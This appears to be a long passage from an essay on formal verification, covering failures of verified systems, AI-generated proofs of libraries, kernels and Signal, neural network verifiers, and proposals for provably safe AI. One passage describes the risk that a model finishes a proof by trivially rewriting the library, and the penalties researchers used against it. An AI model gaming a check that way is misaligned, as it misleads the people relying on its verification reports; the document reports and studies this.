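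CompCert, a C compiler whose proof dates from 2005, provides a cleaner comparison. A compiler's worst bugs are "wrong-code" bugs, in which it silently translates a correct program into one that does something else. CompCert's proof rules these out for the part of the compiler it covers. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proof is eight times as long as the compiler.

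In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including some in every compiler they tested. One of these was CompCert, which has a formally verified core. After about six years of computing time on CompCert, they had found no wrong-code bugs in that core. They found six in the part that reads in the C source, which had no proof at the time. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover some of that part.

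### How verified systems failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified systems, programs that keep data consistent across several computers. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified interface code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. The proofs' guarantees held only if this code worked correctly. One system could lose data if it crashed while saving a copy of its state, and could mistake part of a client's message for an extra command. The team built a tool to test these interfaces, which could find 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

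The other bugs were in specifications and verification tools. One specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so the proof did not rule out repeated execution.

A much more serious gap of this kind affected nearly every Wi-Fi device. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to read some of the traffic anyway. The phone installs the key when it receives the third message, and the access point sends that message again if it receives no reply. An attacker who blocks the reply can make the phone install the same key twice, resetting its packet counter each time.

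The key and the counter together determine a stream of bits, *K*, which the phone combines with each packet using XOR, an operation that cancels itself out when applied twice. After a reset, two packets *P*₁ and *P*₂ use the same stream. The attacker sees both encrypted packets and combines them:

(*P*₁ ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*P*₂ ⊕ *K*) = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

Combining the two encrypted packets cancels out the keystream, so anyone who can guess one packet can work out the other. The 2005 theorem is still true, because the attacker never learns the key, but its proof did not model the phone installing the key.

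Tools also fail, though less often. Fonseca and colleagues found that one system's verification tool could report success when the prover behind it had crashed. More recently, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib, which means running it on huge numbers of random inputs. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use, which the proofs about zlib did not cover.

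Assumptions about hardware have also been wrong. CompCert sometimes produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number such as −44,432, although the instruction only has room for numbers down to −32,768. CompCert's proof relied on a formal description of the processor that left out this limit, because the developers expected the next program in the chain to catch such numbers. It did, so the mistake was harmless. The Meltdown flaw, which researchers disclosed in 2018, was more serious. It let programs on many Intel processors use tiny differences in timing to infer the contents of memory they had no right to read. The proof of seL4 did not model that kind of timing, and seL4's developers had to add a defence for the affected processors.

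In all these cases the proved property held in the model, and the problems came from things outside the model. This record supports Fetzer's argument about physical machines. It gives much less support to the 1979 prediction, because hardly anyone has read the 200,000 lines of seL4's proof, yet the kernel has done about as well as its developers said it would.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

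Verification that took as much work as seL4's was practical only for small, critical programs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because a language model can keep trying until the proof checker accepts its proof. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, points out that AI also increases the demand for proofs, because people understand less of the code that AI agents write for them.

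Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far. In October 2026 the company and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had proved properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. They avoided writing specifications by reusing fuzz tests, the small programs that developers had already written to feed random data to their libraries. Lim and colleagues describe the steps:

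1. Compile a library and one of its fuzz tests into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a public specification. Add checks that turn any invalid use of memory into a crash.
2. Combine the program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generate from them the theorem that the test never fails.
3. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq, and have Rocq's kernel check it.
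4. If Claude finds a real bug, have it patch the library, then generate a new theorem for the patched program and prove that.

Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. Each theorem covers every input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of fuzzing could try a noticeable share of them. Some tests also check that the library works correctly, for example that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, and the theorems for those tests cover this too.

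A model might finish a proof by rewriting the library so that it trivially could not crash. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for people to audit.

Anthropic's verification work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, and the proofs total about 180 million lines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project took a few weeks.

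The theorems apply to programs that do one thing at a time, load no other libraries while running and have a fixed memory budget. Most real programs break at least one of these conditions. Most servers and laptops use x86 or ARM processors instead of RISC-V, and a compiler bug could make the x86 version of a library misbehave even though the RISC-V version has a proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 30 October 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof covering the whole run of an x86 Linux program.

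### Cheaper proofs of deeper properties

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved a property of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system, that is closer to correct behaviour than the mere absence of crashes. Under their main theorem, for example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This requires the kernel to share memory correctly between eight processor cores, handle interruptions at any moment and recover from power cuts.

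Claude wrote most of the proof, which took 102 days and has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official formal model of the RISC-V processor, which is part of the trusted base of any proof that uses it. It still took considerable human effort. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the method and the main specifications, and their instructions to Claude were about three times as long as their paper. They acknowledge that the theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print, so a computer that never printed anything would satisfy it. They ran xv6 to check that it does respond.

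The clearest figures on the time and money verification takes are for curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. Its developers reported that three people had needed five months to verify it. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI system that verified it in 11.4 hours for $467. The comparison overstates the AI system's advantage, because the system started with a statement of what each public function should do and a set of trusted mathematical facts, though it had to supply everything between the two.

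In November 2026 Google DeepMind applied AlphaProof Code to Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced proofs that cover the app's core cryptographic protections down to the level of machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the system's agents took four weeks and wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, although the announcement mentions only "over three million".

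The theorems cover a small test program that uses Signal's code to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. They assume that the underlying cryptographic building blocks are sound and that the attacker has an ordinary computer. Under those assumptions, outsiders cannot read or forge messages, an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and the conversation becomes secure again some time after a break-in. A separate proof, which treats the building blocks as perfect, covers the secrecy of the initial key exchange against a future quantum computer. The proofs do not cover key generation or any part of Signal's code that the test program does not use.

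Google DeepMind's researchers also tested whether the security theorems could expose bugs. They put two old bugs back into copies of the program, and the agents proved that each copy violated one of the theorems. A specification so weak that every program met it would have failed this test. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known.

### From how to prove to what to prove

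Lean's kernel checked the 6.5 million lines, but nobody could prove that the other 26,000 lines, which define security and specify how the processor behaves, were right. Those lines make up 0.4% of the total, but they are about three times as long as seL4's entire C code.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the programmer Alperen Keles (2026) argues that a claim of formal verification is much harder to check than a bug report. Anyone can confirm a bug by running the program and seeing it fail, but checking a verification claim requires people to examine the definitions, the model and the prover. Keles is optimistic about verification in general, but wants people to name the properties they proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

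Keles also explains why this matters more now than it did for seL4 and CompCert. Readers assumed that those projects had proved something worthwhile, because the work took years and the teams' reputations depended on it. Other researchers reviewed the definitions, built on the systems and found bugs in them. This closely resembles the social process De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, except that people were checking the statements instead of the proofs. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of verified software by a thousand, and the number of careful reviewers has certainly not kept up.

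Lim and colleagues show how a correct proof can mislead. Suppose a library lets a program read a file in memory piece by piece. The read function should stop at the end of the file, but it mistakenly limits each request to the file's total size instead of the part that remains. A program that reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte file gets the right data. If it then requests another 40, only 24 remain, but the function copies all 40, including 16 bytes from beyond the end of the file. Attackers use bugs like this to steal passwords from memory.

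The library's fuzz test opens a file, reads from it once and closes it. Claude's method can correctly prove that this test never fails for any input under 64 MB, because a first read is always safe. The theorem does not show that the library is safe, since it covers only a single read. Lim and colleagues conclude that the difficulty has moved from proving things to deciding what to prove.

One proposal is to replace fuzz tests with programs that make any sequence of calls the library permits, so that a theorem covers all code that uses the library correctly. AI agents wrote such programs for 29 libraries by working out the rules from code and documentation, and people checked the results. The theorems will be harder to prove because they have to cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls. Somebody also has to decide what the library permits, and the documentation is often vague about that.

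Giving AI the whole job of formal verification is risky because the formal statements it writes may not mean what was intended. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects examples. In one test, researchers gave an AI system the false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system translated the statement into Lean but made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became a provable theorem. In another test, 89.5% of the Lean statements an agent wrote passed Lean's checks, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. AI-written models of real software had near-perfect syntax but matched the software's behavior only about 46% of the time.

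Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress how much expertise it takes. But the same problem has appeared in mathematics, where the intended statement is usually much clearer than in software. OpenAI published 722 papers written by AI in October 2026. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files (13%) did not state the theorem their papers claimed.

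Most teams have responded by keeping people in charge of the statements. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues had agents build proofs about the compression library liblzma over 1,595 sessions, but kept authority over the models and specifications. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes a proof written mostly by agents, for which engineers compared roughly 500 lines of generated definitions with the originals by hand.

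Testing can also help, because it can catch a formal model that does not match reality. Anthropic's researchers had Claude write and verify an interpreter for part of Python. The proof showed only that the interpreter matched a formal description of Python, so they also ran 1.7 million random programs through both it and the standard interpreter. According to OpenNET, the results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known special cases. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) also recommends combining proof and testing for security software, starting with proofs, then published test cases, then trials against other people's implementations.

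Formal verification works best when people can agree on what correct behaviour is. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear job, and a user interface to the seat, which no formula describes. Most of what people want from an advanced AI system is hard to specify in the same way as a user interface. ARIA, a British research funding agency, is supporting work on specifications for AI, but proofs about a neural network's weights raise further difficulties. For now, the best candidates for verification are the conventional programs around an AI system, such as the kernel that isolates it and the software that controls its permissions. Proofs about these programs now take much less effort than they used to, and advances in AI will probably reduce that effort further.

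### Assumptions that fell in 2026

An assumption behind a proof can turn out to be false later, even if the specification was right and the model accurate at the time. Two examples from 2026 involved assumptions about how hard certain problems are.

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed to solve it grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. Theorists could not prove the hypothesis, but they used it to prove that, if it is true, many other problems have no fast solution method.

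In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis by finding algorithms for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's result came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Earlier proofs that other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true remain valid, but they no longer give any reason to think those problems are hard, because the hypothesis is false. The refutation does not by itself break any cipher, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far too slow to use.

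HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Its security rested on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that in effect halved the strength of its keys (discussed in Green, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, 2026). Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

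Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did no damage. If a company had verified a program that signed documents with HAWK, the attack would have made its signatures much easier to forge, even though the proof that the program followed HAWK's rules would have remained valid. Signal's proofs similarly assume that other methods are hard to break. People accept such assumptions because many experts have tried and failed to break the methods, which is a qualitative judgement. AI systems can now search for attacks much faster than those experts could, so past failures to find one are less reassuring than they were.

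### Errors in a famous proof

AI systems have also tested the standard against which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis compared program verification, a mathematical proof that a community has read and accepted. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry, much as the primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. Its proof fills about 15,000 pages by many authors. Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one case had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with more than 1,200 pages of proof.

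*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a machine-checked version of the whole proof. Dozens of AI agents, directed by staff at the company Axiom Math, wrote it in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor and none that invalidated the theorem.

Both sides of the old dispute can cite this result. Mathematicians were right to believe the theorem despite errors in the written proof, because they had many connected reasons to believe it and could repair a faulty step. But experts had read the proof for decades without noticing errors that turned up within weeks once a machine checked every line. Small errors matter more in programs than in proofs about groups. In the library that Lim and colleagues describe, one wrong quantity in a single line lets an attacker read private memory.

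## Experiments in verifying neural networks

A programmer who wants to prove that a drug pump stops at 10 ml can point to the line of code that compares the total with 10, but a neural network has no such line. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples. The program that runs the network may be short and easy to verify, but reading it reveals almost nothing about how the network will behave, because that depends on the weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them.

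A typical image classifier does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, so any precise question about it is decidable in principle. But computing the answer can take far too long, and people often have no precise question to ask.

The dosing network that Daggitt and colleagues verified had a clear specification, because a safe drug concentration is a number. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful answer, or even of a picture of a cat. Researchers therefore often verify a substitute property called local robustness. They take a picture that the network labels correctly, let every pixel become slightly lighter or darker, and check whether any combination of these changes can alter the label. Local robustness matters because attackers can often fool a network with changes too small for people to notice. But the result covers only slightly altered versions of one picture, and does not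 show that the network would recognise a different cat.

### Two networks small enough to check by hand

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1:

*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

The output *y* is the distance between *a* and *b*, so it is never more than 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove the weaker claim that *y* is at most 1.5.

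The simplest method is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. Since *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because the method bounds the two ReLUs separately, without using the fact that they cannot both be positive.

Splitting the problem into cases restores that information. If *a* ≥ *b*, the second ReLU gives 0 and *y* is *a* − *b*, which is at most 1. If *b* ≥ *a*, the first ReLU gives 0 and *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the claim is proved.

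Working out ranges layer by layer is called bound propagation. A better version carries formulas forward instead of bare numbers. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both ReLUs gives

*y* ≤ (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 + (*b* − *a* + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the verifier proves the claim without splitting anything. It is not always so lucky. Change the network to

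*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)

This output is never more than 1 either, but the same formulas give only *y* ≤ *a* + 1/2, which can be as high as 1.5. To prove that *y* is at most 1.2, the verifier has to split:

1. If *b* ≥ *a*, the first ReLU gives 0, and the second is at most 1. This case is finished.
2. If *a* ≥ *b*, the bound is still 1.5, so the verifier splits this case again.
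   - If *a* + *b* ≥ 1, then *y* = 2*a* − 1, which is at most 1.
   - If *a* + *b* ≤ 1, then *y* = *a* − *b*, which is at most 1.

This procedure is called branch and bound. Two ReLUs can produce four combinations of on and off, but the verifier needed only three cases because the bounds settled one branch without a second split. Each additional ReLU can double the number of combinations, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300. Verification is practical only when good bounds eliminate nearly all of these combinations. This is easier when the inputs can vary only a little, because most ReLUs then stay on or stay off.

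### Reluplex and a limit on speed

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a solver that extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear constraints. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, fixes the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary.

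Katz and colleagues tested their verification algorithm, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Because these inputs have physical meanings, engineers could use them to write safety requirements. One is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods could analyse.

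Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But a method that always quickly found a counterexample, or showed that none exists, could also be used to quickly solve 3-SAT and thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

A small construction shows why. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "*p* or *q* or not *r*" fails only when *p* and *q* are 0 and *r* is 1. ReLU(*r* − *p* − *q*) equals 1 in that case and 0 in every other. A network can add up one such term for each condition in a 3-SAT problem, and the total is 0 only if every condition holds. The inputs might also take values between 0 and 1, so the network adds *p* − ReLU(2*p* − 1) for each variable *p*. This term is 0 when *p* is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the total stays above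 0 if any input is fractional. The network's output can therefore be 0 exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removed some estimates of how slow verification must be in the worst case, but verification is still NP-complete. Some networks may nevertheless be easy to verify, just as some programs can be checked even though the general problem is undecidable.

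### Adding noise to get a guarantee

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues avoided the rapid growth in the number of cases to check by changing the classifier. Their classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them, and uses the most common label. The noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily, so a label that is the most common by a wide margin for one picture must also be the most common for the other.

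The mathematics gives an exact distance. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability *p*, which is more than one half. The label then cannot change unless somebody alters the picture by at least

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

A normally distributed quantity has probability *p* of being less than Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above its average. If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 84%, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1, so *R* is about 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to them.

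One smoothed classifier was provably right on 49% of test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for any alteration of size less than 127/255 (about 0.5). At the time, no other method with a guarantee worked on ImageNet at full resolution. These alterations are very small. One of size 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values in a standard ImageNet picture, changes each value by about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

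Smoothing needs no access to the weights, so it works with very large networks. But the guarantee is statistical, because the computer has to estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies and may occasionally get it wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, and the original network, used on its own, is as easy to fool as before.

### What verifiers could do by 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers give each tool a network, a precise claim about it and a time limit. The tool either proves the claim, finds a counterexample, or reaches no verdict.

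Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results from July 2026 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 and refuting 1,182. A deliberately simple tool, which looks for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting, settled 46%.

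Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. Early attempts took seconds to days to check each claim, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 claims, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They found that 47 of the claims, about a quarter, were false, so a trained network does not necessarily meet a safety requirement that engineers can write down.

The best tool's results on some other sets of questions show what makes a network hard to verify:

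| Networks | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifiers of small pictures (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The largest image generator is much larger than any of the picture classifiers, but only five of its inputs can vary. The last row understates what the tools can do, because the team that supplied those questions had removed pictures that a basic method could verify. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The questions about it allowed changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel.

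The safety certificates involve a richer property than robustness. Each network in this set combines a controller, a model of the machine it controls, and a certificate that marks some of the machine's states as safe. The verifier has to show that no state marked safe breaks the safety rules, and that the controller always moves the machine from a state marked safe to another one. This is the same induction as in the drug pump proof, and it covers every state within fixed limits rather than only inputs near one example. Half of the 12 certificates were wrong.

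Other questions concerned monotonicity, meaning that a prediction moves in only one direction as certain inputs increase. For example, the aerospace company Collins supplied networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. In 2026, the competition introduced a format for stating claims, which can also describe relations between several networks.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One set of verification problems used classifiers trained to resist small changes to pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of these pictures correctly. When each pixel value could change by 2 steps out of 255, one of the trained networks was correct on 83.5% of the unaltered pictures, and the verifier could prove it both correct and robust on 66.0%. When the values could change by 8 steps,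 the figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with this training, 5% of 60,000 checks on six such networks exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds.

These networks are still tiny compared with a language model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights, almost 3,000 times as many as VGG-16. The competition also included image classifiers built as transformers, the design that language models use. But these had at most 76,000 weights and two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify.

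Faster verifiers would not solve the problem of specifying what to prove. One benchmark, safeNLP, concerns chatbots that should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. It starts with a sentence that asks this and uses a language model to turn each of several generated rewordings into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point. The verifier must prove that a small network gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box around those points. The box contains infinitely many points, but a user might phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and some points inside it might represent sentences with a different meaning. The proof also covers only the small network, so the language model, the largest network in the system, remains unverified.

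### When verifiers are wrong

In the competition, a tool gained 10 points for a right verdict and lost 150 for a wrong one. Wrong verdicts were still common. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Another tool gave 955, largely because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

False proofs are harder to catch than false refutations, which anyone can expose by running the network on the supposed counterexample. If one tool reports that a claim holds and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organisers have to accept the result. They therefore include some networks for which they already know whether the claim holds. One set of these networks encodes 3-SAT problems, much as described above. Another, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual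 search methods.

Rounding also complicates verification. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but chips round the result of each step, and different chips can round differently. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes counterexamples that refuted a claim on one machine but not on another. In earlier years the organisers allowed for this by accepting counterexamples very slightly outside the permitted input range. In principle, one tool could then correctly prove a claim while another received credit for refuting it. The 2026 rules require every counterexample to stay exactly within the permitted range.

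Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created Vibecheck, the tool that came second, in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions in the main track, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. For the reason just given, the organisers cannot detect every mistake. If they could, this record would put the tool's error rate below about 0.1% on similar questions, by the rule of three.

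A better solution is for the verifier to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check, as Lean's kernel does for mathematics. Such proofs can be very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents a way to remove facts that the verifier derived but the proof does not need. This made proofs 37% to 82% smaller but increased verification time by 7% to 20%. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every claim that a tool reports as true.

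### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Branch and bound works through a network's arithmetic without using any knowledge of the method the network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that method. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues asked whether knowing it could shorten a proof. They studied small, single-layer transformers trained to report the largest number in a short list.

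One way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A language model that reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000 possible inputs, which is too many to test.

The small transformer gives the most weight, or "attention", to the largest number in a list and copies that number to its output. A proof can use this to avoid checking every list. Roughly speaking, it checks for each pair of numbers that the network attends more strongly to the larger one, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons. It then checks that the network copies each number correctly, and calculates how much the remaining numbers in a list could interfere. The result is a lower limit on the network's accuracy.

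Gross and colleagues found that proofs could be shorter when they used more of the mechanism. Such a proof also tests the explanation of the mechanism, and most explanations of what happens inside a network face no test as strict. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a network and an explanation of it, and returns a worst-case lower bound on the network's performance. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the program has to allow for more possible errors, and the bound becomes too low to be useful.

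The limits were still lower than the networks' real accuracy, mainly because of what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". A trained network never follows its method exactly but deviates from it in many small ways that look like noise. A proof has to allow for all these deviations pushing in the worst direction at once. If 100 deviations of 0.01 each have random directions, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. Without information about their directions, a proof has to allow for a total of 1, which may be enough to change the answer. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens. These would give tighter limits, but they are unreliable if an attacker, or the network's own training, might have aligned the deviations.

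They also could do little to shorten the part of the proof about what the network copies, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the network from their proofs. Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues went further with small networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. They found structure that earlier explanations had missed and used it to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time that checking every input would take. The earlier explanations had given no useful lower bound on accuracy.

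Both tasks have an exact right answer, so the specification took one line. If the method ever works on a large language model, somebody will still have to define which answers count as correct.

### Proving which model answered

Cryptographers can already prove a claim about a model with 400 billion weights, though the claim is not about how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) points out that people who use an AI model over the internet cannot tell which model is answering. A company that passes on their requests might substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the replies.

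Anthropic and its collaborators built a prototype, FlashProve, that lets users check that a particular model produced a reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Each reply then comes with a proof that the committed model produced it. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results of the team's tests on Llama 4 Maverick. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) is about 19 megabytes, and a user can check it in about 20 seconds. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much computation per graphics processor as running the model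 normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the computation required by existing systems as prohibitive.

Users of the system still have to trust some parts of it without proof. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, meaning that a provider cannot get a false claim past the checker. They wrote one checker in Lean and a faster one in C++, and the two agreed on every test. But Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so people have to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. If a bug made it produce a false proof, the checker should reject it, but a bug might also reveal something about the weights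 that the provider meant to keep secret.

FlashProve's proofs show that a particular set of weights produced a particular reply, but not that the reply is safe. A proof would be just as valid if the reply gave a user instructions for making a poison. Similarly, a proof of this kind for the drug pump would show that the pump is running the program the manufacturer named, but not that the program limits the dose.

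This is still useful to anyone who tests AI models for safety. At present, a company could change a model after outside evaluators test it, and the evaluators cannot confirm that the public is using the version they examined. With a proof for each reply, users could check that they were getting the model the evaluators approved. The value of that approval would depend on the evaluators' tests and judgement.

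## Proposals for AI with mathematical safety guarantees

Some researchers want to go further than FlashProve and prove that acting on an AI system's output will not hurt anyone. One example that both they and their critics discuss is the DNA synthesis machine, which builds DNA molecules from a sequence of letters typed into a computer. Biologists use these machines for ordinary research, but a terrorist with help from a capable AI system might use one to make a virus. The researchers propose a machine that refuses to make any sequence without a proof that it is harmless.

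### Hardware that runs only proved programs

The most ambitious proposal is *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. It starts from the fact that even a superintelligent AI system cannot prove a false statement. Checking a proof is also easy, and one proof checker has only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore accept programs and designs from an AI system they do not trust, as long as each comes with a proof and the system had no part in writing the checker.

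Under their plan, powerful chips would run only proof-carrying code. Drones, robots and DNA synthesis machines would contain secure hardware that checks each action against a formal rule before allowing it, an arrangement they call a provable contract. Further rules would govern changes to the contracts, for instance by requiring a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro think requiring proofs of safety would stop a bioterrorist at several points. An AI system that designs molecules would release only designs with a proof that they are safe for people. Chips would not run uncertified AI programs, the synthesis machine would not start without a proof, and drones that might spread the virus would not take off. These barriers are not fully independent, because the design program and the synthesis machine would probably use the same definition of a harmless sequence, so one mistake in it could defeat both.

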